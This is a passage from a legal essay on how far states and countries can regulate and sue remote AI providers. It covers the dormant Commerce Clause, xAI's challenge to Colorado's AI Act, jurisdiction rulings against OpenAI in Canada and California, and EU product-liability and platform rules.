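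In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), the New York pornography case that Goldsmith and Sykes criticised, a federal judge applied this reasoning to the internet. Websites that could not keep New Yorkers out would have had to follow New York's law for everyone. She also found that the law failed the *Pike* test, partly because New York could do little about material from abroad. She concluded that the internet, like the railways, needed uniform rules. Two years later, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states upheld an order blocking a similar New Mexico law.

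### What the pork case decided

California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Pork producers argued that meat from one pig is sold in many states, so most farmers would have to follow California's rule for all their pigs.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected a rule that would make a state law almost always invalid if, in practice, it controls commerce in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Healy* and similar cases involved states favouring their own residents over outsiders. Connecticut, for example, had tried to secure the region's lowest beer prices for its own residents. He added that many ordinary state laws affect conduct in other states.

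The producers also lost under *Pike*, but by only five votes to four. The four dissenters thought the producers had described a substantial burden and wanted to send the case back to the lower court. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, report that the dissenters relied on a 9.2% rise in costs and a total cost of $290 million to $348 million. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the burden was substantial, but voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh financial costs against a moral objection to cruelty.

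An AI provider might therefore do better than the pork producers. A law against dangerous medical advice aims to prevent injuries, which judges have long weighed against costs in cases about trucks and trains. That would answer Barrett's objection and might produce a majority for the provider if the burden were heavy enough. But judges tend to trust a state's assessment of safety, and the provider would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the benefit.

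*Ross* left room for a narrower territorial limit on state laws. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished California's law from one that directly regulates transactions in other states between people with no connection to the state. Laws that control prices in other states also remain vulnerable. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law because it limited what drug manufacturers could charge wholesalers in sales outside the state. According to *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, the court held that such a law can be invalid even if it does not discriminate. A law that requires testing or documenting a model neither controls prices nor regulates only transactions between outsiders, so the Minnesota case helps AI companies only by analogy.

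If P were in another country, it could also argue that the state's law interferes with federal control of foreign trade. In a 1979 case about taxes on Japanese shipping containers, the Supreme Court asked whether a state's action kept the federal government from speaking "with one voice" to other countries. The Court was more lenient toward states in 1994, when it let California count multinational companies' worldwide income when calculating their state tax, partly because Congress had known of the practice and not stopped it. Congress also knows about state AI laws and has not stopped them, which weakens P's argument.

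### The case against state rules on training

Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They argue that AI companies lack the choices pork farmers had, which saved California's pork law. A farmer could raise every pig to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. A developer whose model anyone can download cannot keep it out of a state. It also cannot publish a safety plan for just one state, because the plan describes how it develops the model for everyone. Pork producers could also pass some costs on to customers, whereas many chatbot users pay nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat the free service as the company's choice.

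They also object to thresholds that depend on activity elsewhere. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models that were expensive to train, wherever the training took place, so it could apply to a Texas developer because of what the developer spent in Texas. But a threshold only determines who has a duty. For example, South Dakota could exempt small companies based on their worldwide revenue without regulating their business in France.

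In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), testimony to a congressional committee, Frazier argues that a pig is the same product under either of two states' rules, but two states' training rules would produce two different AI models. Because laboratories cannot afford fifty training runs, on his account, voters in other states would have to live with a model shaped by legislators they did not elect. He would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave the development of the most advanced models to Congress.

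Frazier's contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the pork producers also said that they could not separate California's supply from everyone else's, and they lost. A different rule also doesn't always require a different training run. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which is very expensive, and then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples. P could fine-tune a version for Colorado at a small fraction of the cost of a new model. Frazier's point holds for rules on the pretraining itself, such as a ban on using certain data, because P would have to pretrain again to remove the data only for Colorado.

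By 2026 Frazier doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause would be enough to stop one state's AI law from governing models used nationwide. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he proposed a different rule, which he traced to *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). In that case, Washington State had refused to let a man run a bus between Seattle and Portland because it considered the route adequately served, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state. Frazier argued that this and later cases bar state laws that close off national markets, regulate piecemeal a subject that needs one national rule, or hinder federal policy.

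*Buck* supports the ban on closing markets much better than it supports a general demand for uniformity. In that case, Washington State decided who could compete, whereas a state that requires a safety report lets any company that files one sell there. Frazier presents the doctrine as a proposal for scholars and courts to refine. He also accepts that if a court used it to strike down a state law, and Congress had no power to act, there would be no rule.

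### The reply that providers choose their markets

Defenders of state laws can answer, as Goldsmith did for countries, that P can leave Colorado if complying with its rules costs more than the business there is worth, and that leaving would not affect anyone in Ohio. If P can also pass Goldsmith and Volokh's test by locating its users cheaply and reliably, a law limited to local users does not dictate what P does elsewhere, and the facts *Pataki* relied on no longer hold.

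The Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gives this reply some support. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 and noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* concludes that courts should now judge state internet laws by what companies can do, including locating their users and switching features on and off by state.

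*Paxton* was a free-speech case, however, and the justices did not have to decide how far Texas could affect commerce in other states. The industry's response is better evidence. In March 2024 Pornhub, one of the largest pornographic websites, blocked visitors from Texas and kept operating in most other states. Some Texans got round the block with VPNs, but the site did not have to follow Texas's law in Ohio.

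The essay goes too far in saying that existing state AI laws do not require a nationwide design. A notice or an age check can be limited to one state, but a safety plan that P must follow covers its work everywhere. P also has less freedom to leave a state if that state is California, or if P has already published the model as a file. Location tools help P decide what to show a user, but they don't show which state's residents a business customer is evaluating.

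### xAI's case against Colorado

That last problem is central to the first major Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law. On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act. The Act, due to take effect on 30 June, required developers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

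xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims, two of them under the Commerce Clause. The company objects that the law applies wherever an AI system affects "a single" Colorado resident. It gives the example of a health care company with no offices in Colorado that buys access to Grok from xAI in California. If the company uses Grok in a medical decision about a Coloradan who visits one of its clinics in another state, xAI could be liable. To support this claim, xAI cites a 2022 ruling against a Minnesota law that applied to precious-metal dealers whenever they traded with a Minnesota resident, anywhere in the world.

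The example is a good one because the request to Grok would come from the clinic's computers, so xAI would have no way to tell that the patient lived in Colorado. But xAI still has a connection to Colorado. In its complaint, xAI says it has no offices in the state but does business there, with Colorado companies as customers and many registered Grok users. A judge could stop Colorado from applying the law to clinics in other states and still let the state enforce it for decisions made in Denver.

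xAI argues under the *Pike* test that it would have to alter its products nationwide, and perhaps retrain Grok, to address a risk that Colorado's legislature had never documented. State and federal laws already forbid discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. But xAI also explains in its complaint that developers can steer a model without retraining it, by adding standing instructions to every query or filtering answers before users see them. P could use different instructions for customers in Colorado. These methods would work less well against discrimination than against dangerous advice, because a filter can recognise bomb-making instructions in one answer, while bias against older applicants may show up only across a thousand decisions.

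The case between xAI and Colorado is before Chief Judge Daniel Domenico in Denver. Both sides have helpful precedents from the appeals court above him. xAI quotes the 1999 New Mexico decision, which treated the internet as needing national rules. Colorado can point to a 2015 decision that upheld the state's renewable electricity quota and confined *Healy* to laws about prices. Gorsuch wrote that opinion as an appeals judge, eight years before *Ross*.

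The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation. Although Trump's executive order had suggested Commerce Clause challenges, the department relied only on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that bars most official distinctions by race. It argued that companies would have to consider race and sex to avoid liability under Colorado's law. The department had a procedural reason for this choice, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join any equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important. The judge admitted the department the same day.

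On 27 April the court approved a pause that all three parties had requested. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, a court order blocking the law. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to make that request. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

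The legislature passed one within weeks, and the governor signed it on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, Weiser must adopt rules on the new law's disclosure duties by 1 January 2027, when it takes effect. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. If he adopted them on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file its request, and Colorado could not enforce the law in the meantime.

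The change removes xAI's best evidence of a nationwide burden, because a developer can give customers documents about a model without altering it. The complaint about territory remains in a different form. CFO Dive reports that the new law protects Colorado residents, people seeking opportunities in Colorado, and anyone evaluated by a company doing business in Colorado. Read literally, the last group could include a Floridian who applies for a job in Miami with a national chain that has shops in Denver. Weiser's rules or a court may well define this group more narrowly.

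As of 16 November 2026, the docket showed no ruling on any of xAI's claims, so no court had decided whether the old or the new version of Colorado's law violates the Commerce Clause.

### xAI's other lawsuits

xAI's suits against other states do not raise the question. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak and leave it guessing about how much to disclose. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

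In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on technology that turns pictures of clothed people into realistic nude images, arguing only that the ban violates the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win, and the company appealed.

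These choices are understandable because the state must usually meet a stricter test if a company's free-speech argument succeeds than it would under *Pike*, where the law normally survives. AB 2013 would also be a poor target for a Commerce Clause claim, since a developer can publish a summary without changing the model.

### Which duties stay in one state

A state law is safest under the Commerce Clause if P can limit its compliance to people in that state. A useful second test, from *Healy*, is to imagine that every state passed its own version of the law. The table applies both tests to the main duties in state AI laws and proposals.

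| Duty | Can P confine it to one state? | If every state had its own version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Yes, by location | Software picks the right notice |
| Checking users' ages | Mostly, by location | Different checks in different states |
| Reporting serious incidents | The report goes to one state, but the incident may happen anywhere | Many forms and deadlines, which P can meet together |
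| Publishing and following a safety plan | No | One plan can cover them all unless the states require conflicting measures |
| Limits on release | Yes if P runs the model itself, no if people can download it | A hosted model might be available in some states only |
| Limits on training | Only with a separate model | Two states' rules might be impossible to meet with one model |

Mistakes about location matter more for some duties than others. If P shows Colorado's notice to a few people in Wyoming, they only spend a second reading it, but if P asks them for identity documents, they lose some privacy because of a law that does not apply to them.

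Large penalties can also extend a state's rule beyond its borders. Minnesota's ban on nude images carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. Suppose that each day 1,000 people in Minnesota ask P's image generator for something the law forbids, and that P blocks only the requests its software places in Minnesota. If the software places 5% of them in another state, P would produce 50 illegal images a day, with possible penalties of $25 million. The sensible response would be to block such requests everywhere. Minnesota's law would then govern the whole country in practice, although P could technically have confined it to Minnesota. Few people would regret that for nude images, but the same pressure would apply to a ban on advice about abortion or guns, where the states disagree.

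Requiring incident reports creates little conflict. When a state asks P about an incident in another state, it wants information relevant to the safety of its own residents, who use the same model, and the state does not tell P how to respond to the incident.

Requirements for safety plans fall between requirements to report and limits on training. California and New York let developers write most of the plan but require them to follow it. If a state instead prescribed the tests and the results that should stop a release, it would be regulating how models are developed.

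How far a state's limits on release reach beyond its borders depends largely on how P supplies the model. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If P ran such a model on its own servers, it could have blocked New Yorkers and served everyone else. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer in Washington State who wanted to publish an open model might have had to withhold it from the whole country. The final law dropped this ban and relies on published plans and incident reports.

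Limits on training are the most open to legal challenge, especially if a small state adopts them. Colorado has less than 2% of the US population. If P earned $1 billion a year across the country, it might earn about $18 million in Colorado, too little to justify pretraining a separate model for $200 million. P would have to change the model for everyone or leave Colorado. The pork producers faced a similar choice and lost their case, so the high cost alone would probably not be enough for P to win. P's case would be much stronger if another state required the opposite, because then no single model would be legal in both.

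A state can also try to restrict development through the courts, without passing an AI law. Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). OpenAI is based in California, so such an order would regulate work in another state and affect users in all fifty. An order to stop serving Floridians would protect them from ChatGPT's answers and would be much easier to defend under the Commerce Clause. But it would not protect them from what someone in Georgia did with the model, which is the kind of harm that leads states to regulate development.

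## Where an injured person can sue a remote AI provider

An injured person does not need an AI law to sue an AI company. Most claims so far have relied on older law, such as negligence, product liability and copyright. Suppose a subscriber in country B follows a chatbot's advice, ends up in hospital and sues provider P, which has no office there. Before a judge can decide whether P did anything wrong, P can raise three objections:

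- The court has no power to hear a case against P.
- Another country's law applies. Lawyers call this choice of law, and a court may have to apply foreign law, as the Dutch court did when it applied Nigerian law to Shell.
- The law that applies does not cover what P did, because P did it somewhere else.

A judge may reject one objection and accept another, so a person who wins the right to sue in B may still lose the claim.

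### Minimum contacts

In the US, courts in a company's home state may hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. A company's home states are normally the one where it is incorporated and the one where it has its headquarters. Courts in other states may hear only claims connected with the company's dealings there. The Supreme Court set the modern test for such claims in *International Shoe Co. v. Washington* (1945), in which Washington State wanted the company to pay into its unemployment fund. International Shoe had its headquarters in Missouri and no office in Washington, but it employed about a dozen salesmen there, who showed customers samples and sent the orders to St. Louis. The Court held that a state's courts may hear a case if the defendant has "minimum contacts" with the state, enough to make the lawsuit fair, and that years of regular selling met this test.

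Courts now ask whether the defendant deliberately did business in the state or aimed its conduct there, whether the claim arises from or relates to those activities, and whether hearing the case would be reasonable. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned how closely the claim must relate to the activities. A woman had died in Montana and a man had suffered a brain injury in Minnesota in accidents involving Ford vehicles. Ford had designed, built and first sold the vehicles elsewhere, and later owners had brought them into the two states. Ford argued that nothing it did in either state had caused the accidents. All eight justices who took part ruled against Ford because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states.

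By the same reasoning, a woman who opened a chatbot account in Oregon and later moved to Montana could probably sue P in Montana, provided P also sought subscribers there. But the Court said it was not addressing internet transactions, and it distinguished Ford from a hobbyist who occasionally sells carved decoys online.

The firm that builds on P's model raises a harder problem. In *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court* (1987), Asahi, a Japanese company, had sold tyre valves to a Taiwanese manufacturer, whose inner tubes reached California. After a motorcycle crash there, the manufacturer tried to make Asahi share the cost. Nearly all the justices thought it unreasonable to make Asahi defend that dispute in California, but they split on whether it had any real link with the state. Four thought Asahi had to do more than know its valves ended up there, such as advertise or design them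 for Californian buyers, while four others thought a regular flow of sales was enough. In 2011 the Court considered the problem again, after a British machine had injured a worker in New Jersey, and again no majority agreed on the reasoning. P is in much the same position as Asahi towards people whom the firm's product harms in another state.

### Shopify's cookies and Innetra's two subscribers

Some lower courts used to protect online companies that treated every state alike. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought sportswear on his phone from a Californian retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment, and Briskin sued it for secretly putting cookies on his phone and collecting his data. Shopify replied that it ran the same platform everywhere and had not singled out California.

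In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, voted ten to one to reject Shopify's defence that it did business nationwide and had not targeted California. Shopify had installed software on a customer's phone, knowing that the phone was in California. The majority thought that a company should not escape every state's courts by directing its business at all of them. The dissenting judge objected that jurisdiction would now depend on wherever a customer happened to carry a phone.

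The *Briskin* ruling helps people who sue chatbot providers, because a provider usually knows roughly where a user is and collects the user's questions, but they must still show that the provider has a deliberate link to the place where they sue. In March 2026, Noel Wise, a federal judge in northern California who has to follow *Briskin*, dismissed a copyright suit by the American broadcaster Dish against Innetra, a company based in Wales. She ruled that Innetra had not directed any of its activities towards the United States. According to Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer's Alleged Piracy* (2026), Dish had been allowed to look for evidence of American business and found only two brief subscribers. A provider that blocks American IP addresses and has a few users with VPNs would have a similar defence, but one that bills thousands of Americans would not.

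A foreign provider's American users may also be spread so thinly that no state has many. For claims under federal law, such as copyright, federal courts can count a foreign defendant's links with the whole country if no state's courts could hear the case. Most physical injury claims come under state law, so the injured person still has to show that the provider has a link with one state.

Congress could probably make it easier for Americans to sue foreign AI providers in US courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a 2019 law that let American victims of terrorist attacks abroad sue the PLO and the Palestinian Authority in federal court. The Court held that the Constitution limits federal power over foreign defendants less tightly than it limits the power of the states, which must also respect one another's authority. It did not say how far Congress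 could go, and it relied partly on the law's narrow scope and connection with foreign policy. A law that let Americans sue any foreign chatbot provider they used would go further than the 2019 law, but the users would at least be in the United States.

American families who blame a chatbot for a death have often avoided disputes over jurisdiction by suing where the company is based. Megan Garcia instead sued Character Technologies, a Californian company, in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. The company's two founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and allowed Garcia to gather evidence about the founders' links with Florida. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so *Garcia v. Character Technologies* gives little guidance about a provider that contests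 jurisdiction.

### *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*

The fullest ruling on a remote AI provider comes from Ontario. In 2024 Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI there for copying their articles to train ChatGPT. They claimed breach of copyright, breach of their websites' terms of use and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). OpenAI argued that it had no presence in Ontario because its headquarters, staff and servers were elsewhere, and that an American court should hear the case.

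Canadian courts look for one of several recognised links, which the Supreme Court of Canada listed in 2012 and lower courts have since extended:

- The defendant lives or is based in the province.
- The defendant carries on business there.
- The defendant committed the alleged wrong there.
- Someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.
- Property connected with the claim is there.

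An Ontario court is presumed to have jurisdiction if a case has any one of several recognised links to the province, though the defendant can rebut this by showing that the link is too weak. On 7 November 2025, in a lawsuit by publishers against OpenAI, Justice Jessica Kimmel found three such links, based on OpenAI's business, alleged wrongdoing and contracts in Ontario. OpenAI's crawler had collected material from Canadian websites, which OpenAI used to develop its models. OpenAI also advertised in Ontario, held trademarks, made contracts there and sold its services to people in the province. Courts in British Columbia had earlier held that Google did business in their province on similar facts. At this stage, the publishers needed to show only a good arguable case that OpenAI had copied their work in Ontario and broken their terms of use.

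Justice Kimmel ruled that six OpenAI companies had to answer the claims and dismissed the claims against four others. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, a notice by the publishers' law firm, lists the six, which include the parent, OpenAI Inc. An injured person therefore has to identify the companies in a group that run the service. Kimmel also refused to leave the case to the American courts. A Canadian judge gives up a case in this way only if the defendant shows that another court would clearly be more appropriate, and OpenAI had not shown this.

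National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) concluded that American companies can face lawsuits in Canada even if all their servers and employees are abroad. This result matters most for P, but the reasoning has a weak point. In the 2012 case, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that carrying on business requires "some form of actual, not only virtual, presence", such as an office or regular visits. It left open whether online trade could count. Later judgments repeated the actual-presence requirement, and Kimmel did not discuss them.

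The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 (The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). By then, Canadian publishers had also sued Anthropic in Ontario (The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026).

OpenAI made a similar argument in India, where the news agency ANI sued it in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. OpenAI said that it had no office or servers in India and had trained its models elsewhere. The Ontario court settled jurisdiction first, but the Delhi judge listed it as one of four questions to decide, along with whether storing ANI's articles for training infringed copyright. Indian law lets copyright owners sue where they themselves do business. In 2014 the Delhi High Court let an American wrestling company sue in Delhi because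 it sold goods to people there through its website, although it had no office in the city. OpenAI announced an Indian office in 2025, which would weaken its objection in later cases.

### Training abroad as a defence

OpenAI has lost only the argument about which court hears the publishers' claims. It can still argue that Canadian copyright law does not cover copying in the United States, and Meta has already won on that point. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after the Ontario appeal, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States. Similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

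*Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) is a clearer example because nobody doubted that the English court could hear a case against Stability AI, a London company. Getty accused it of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. English copyright law forbids copying in the United Kingdom, but Stability had trained the model on rented computers abroad. Getty had no good evidence of any training in the UK and dropped the training claim during the trial.

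Getty still argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had imported. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith also rejected this argument. She accepted that an imported article could be intangible, but found that the model did not contain or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about early versions that sometimes produced images with its watermark.

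An AI provider could defeat a copyright claim in one country by training its model in another, but this defence would not work well against a claim for physical injury. Copyright is a separate right in each country and generally covers only acts done there, whereas the law governing an injury claim usually depends on where the person was harmed. If a man in Manchester is harmed by a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended, an English judge would normally apply English law, wherever the model was trained. The judge could also allow him to sue a foreign provider in England because he suffered damage there.

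### Canadian victims in a Californian court

A person who can sue at home may still prefer the provider's home court. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she had opened another. The victims say that two OpenAI employees had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

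In March the family of a 12-year-old girl with a severe brain injury sued OpenAI in British Columbia. They soon withdrew the suit, and in April their lawyers refiled it, along with others, in federal court in northern California. The provincial government also sued there on 21 September (Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits.

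John Rice, the victims' lawyer, explained the choice of California to Mach (2026) in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*. British Columbia's wrongful death law mainly replaces the money the dead person would have provided, so a child's parents may recover very little. Canada also caps damages for pain and suffering. Its Supreme Court set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and inflation has since raised it to more than C$400,000. Rice said the damages available in Canada were "massively dwarfed" by those in California.

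California's courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI because it is based there. OpenAI still asked the judge to decline the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court turn down a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care, and that the witnesses and records were there. OpenAI also said the province's interest outweighed California's "generalized interest" in regulating local companies. The victims replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the shooter's account worked in California.

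In Ontario, OpenAI had argued that an American court should hear the publishers' claims against it. The positions are not strictly contradictory, since OpenAI did the disputed copying in the United States and the shooting happened in Canada. But in each case OpenAI wanted to move the dispute out of the court the plaintiffs had chosen.

American precedent helps OpenAI on one point. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the families of Scots who had died in a plane crash in Scotland sued the aircraft's makers in the United States, where the law favoured them more. The Supreme Court allowed the case to be dismissed so that it could be heard in Scotland. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's, and that smaller damages abroad are normally no reason to keep the case. The victims' better argument is that people in California decided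 not to call the police, whereas much of the evidence in *Piper* was in Scotland.

If a judge sends such a case to a foreign court, the defendant usually has to accept that court's jurisdiction first. An American court required this of Union Carbide in 1986, when it sent the Bhopal gas disaster lawsuits to India. A provider that gets a case dismissed on these terms can no longer object that it has no presence in the victims' country.

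Suing in California also has disadvantages for the victims. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also denied any duty to warn the police. A Canadian court would apply Canada's guarantee of free expression instead of the First Amendment. That guarantee restrains governments and would matter less in a suit between private parties.

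Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has already had to consider British Columbia's interests. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the province's privacy law as a reason to seal them, but The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the province opposed sealing. As of 5 December, no ruling had been reported on whether the suits belonged in California.

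### Terms of service

A provider can try to control where disputes are heard through its terms of service. A forum clause names the courts that will hear disputes, and an arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead. American courts usually enforce both, even if the customer had no chance to negotiate. In 1991 the Supreme Court held a couple from Washington State to a clause on their cruise tickets that required them to sue in Florida. OpenAI's terms for American users require arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account.

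These clauses mainly bind people who accepted them. The children at the school in Tumbler Ridge had no agreement with OpenAI that covered the shooter's account. States differ on whether a clause binds the family of a user who dies, and a child can often cancel a contract.

Canadian courts are less willing to enforce such terms against consumers. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada let a British Columbia woman sue Facebook in her home province for using her name and picture in advertisements, although the terms required her to sue in California. In 2020 it refused to enforce a clause requiring an Uber driver in Ontario to arbitrate in Amsterdam, with initial fees of about US$14,500. He earned C$400 to C$600 a week, so in practice the clause left him with no remedy.

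In the European Union, the Brussels I Regulation of 2012 allows a consumer to sue a business in the courts of the consumer's own country if the business directs its activities there and the contract falls within those activities, even if the business is based outside the EU. A forum clause agreed before the dispute can give the consumer more courts to choose from but cannot remove the consumer's right to sue at home. Under a separate regulation, a choice of, say, Californian law cannot remove the mandatory protections of the consumer's home law. An arbitration clause that the consumer could not negotiate will often be invalid as an unfair term.

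A user in Milan who pays €20 a month for P's chatbot could therefore sue P in Italy. Free users may be able to do the same. In 2018 the Court of Justice let the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems sue Facebook in Vienna over his own free account, but it did not let him use the consumer rule for claims that other users had transferred to him. The rule is therefore less useful for group claims than for individual ones.

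A job applicant whom P's model wrongly rejected has no contract with P, so they cannot use the consumer rule. If P is based outside the EU, each member state's own rules determine whether the applicant can sue there. Some of these rules are broad. French law, for example, lets French nationals sue foreigners in French courts. The Brussels I Regulation extends that right to anyone living in France, so a Brazilian in Paris could sue P there. The applicant could still have trouble collecting the money if P has no assets in France.

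### Products made outside the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with that problem by making someone inside the EU liable for a foreign manufacturer's product. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work.

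The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that puts that software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from several others. The table shows who would be liable for P.

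| How P's model reaches the EU | Who is liable besides P |
| --- | --- |
| A German company imports a toy with P's chatbot inside | The importer, and the toy's manufacturer |
| P has appointed an authorised representative in Ireland | The representative |
| A foreign device contains P's model, with no importer or representative in the EU | The EU warehouse or delivery business that handles the device |
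| A shop sells such a device and nobody in the EU can be identified as responsible | The shop, if it fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month |
| A firm in Spain builds its own product on P's model | The firm, as manufacturer |
| P sells subscriptions directly over the internet | Probably nobody |

The list works well for goods, because someone has to bring them into the EU and deliver them. No separate company imports or stores a subscription to a remote chatbot. An injured user could still sue P, but there would be nobody in Europe to pay compensation unless P had a representative there. The EU AI Act requires some foreign providers to appoint one. That representative would probably be liable under the directive too, because the directive covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for the manufacturer.

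The directive gives the injured person some help if P does not cooperate. Anyone who shows a plausible claim can ask the court to order P to disclose relevant evidence. If P ignores the order, the court must presume that the product was defective, although P may rebut this. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules help a court in Italy decide a case without access to P's laboratory in country A.

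Bad advice may still fall outside the directive, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, since the advice was not part of the physical paper. P could say the same of a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer. The injured person could reply that a chatbot's function is to produce answers, so an answer that poisons someone suggests a defect in the software itself. No court has yet decided between these arguments under the new directive.

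## Online-platform laws and the duty to appoint a local representative

Governments wrote their online-platform laws mainly for social networks, search engines and marketplaces. Many of these operate from abroad, so the laws had to define how much of a link with a country a platform must have before they apply. Some also require a foreign provider to appoint a local representative, a person or firm in that country that answers to its authorities. The provider could do this without opening an office there.

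### Substantial connection and links with the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies to "intermediary services" offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. These are services that transmit or store information supplied by others, as well as search engines. The provider must have a "substantial connection to the Union". An establishment in the EU, "a significant number of recipients" in a member state relative to its population, or "the targeting of activities towards one or more Member States" is enough. The signs of targeting are similar to those under the GDPR and include offering an app in a country's app store. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough on its own.

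Unlike the GDPR, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can apply to a service that never aimed at Europe but became popular there. One test is whether the service has a significant number of users relative to a member state's population, so a provider can meet it with fewer users in a small country. For example, 50,000 users would be about 9% of the population in Malta but 0.06% in Germany. The DSA does not specify what share is significant, so a provider with 50,000 Maltese users could not be sure whether the law applied to it.

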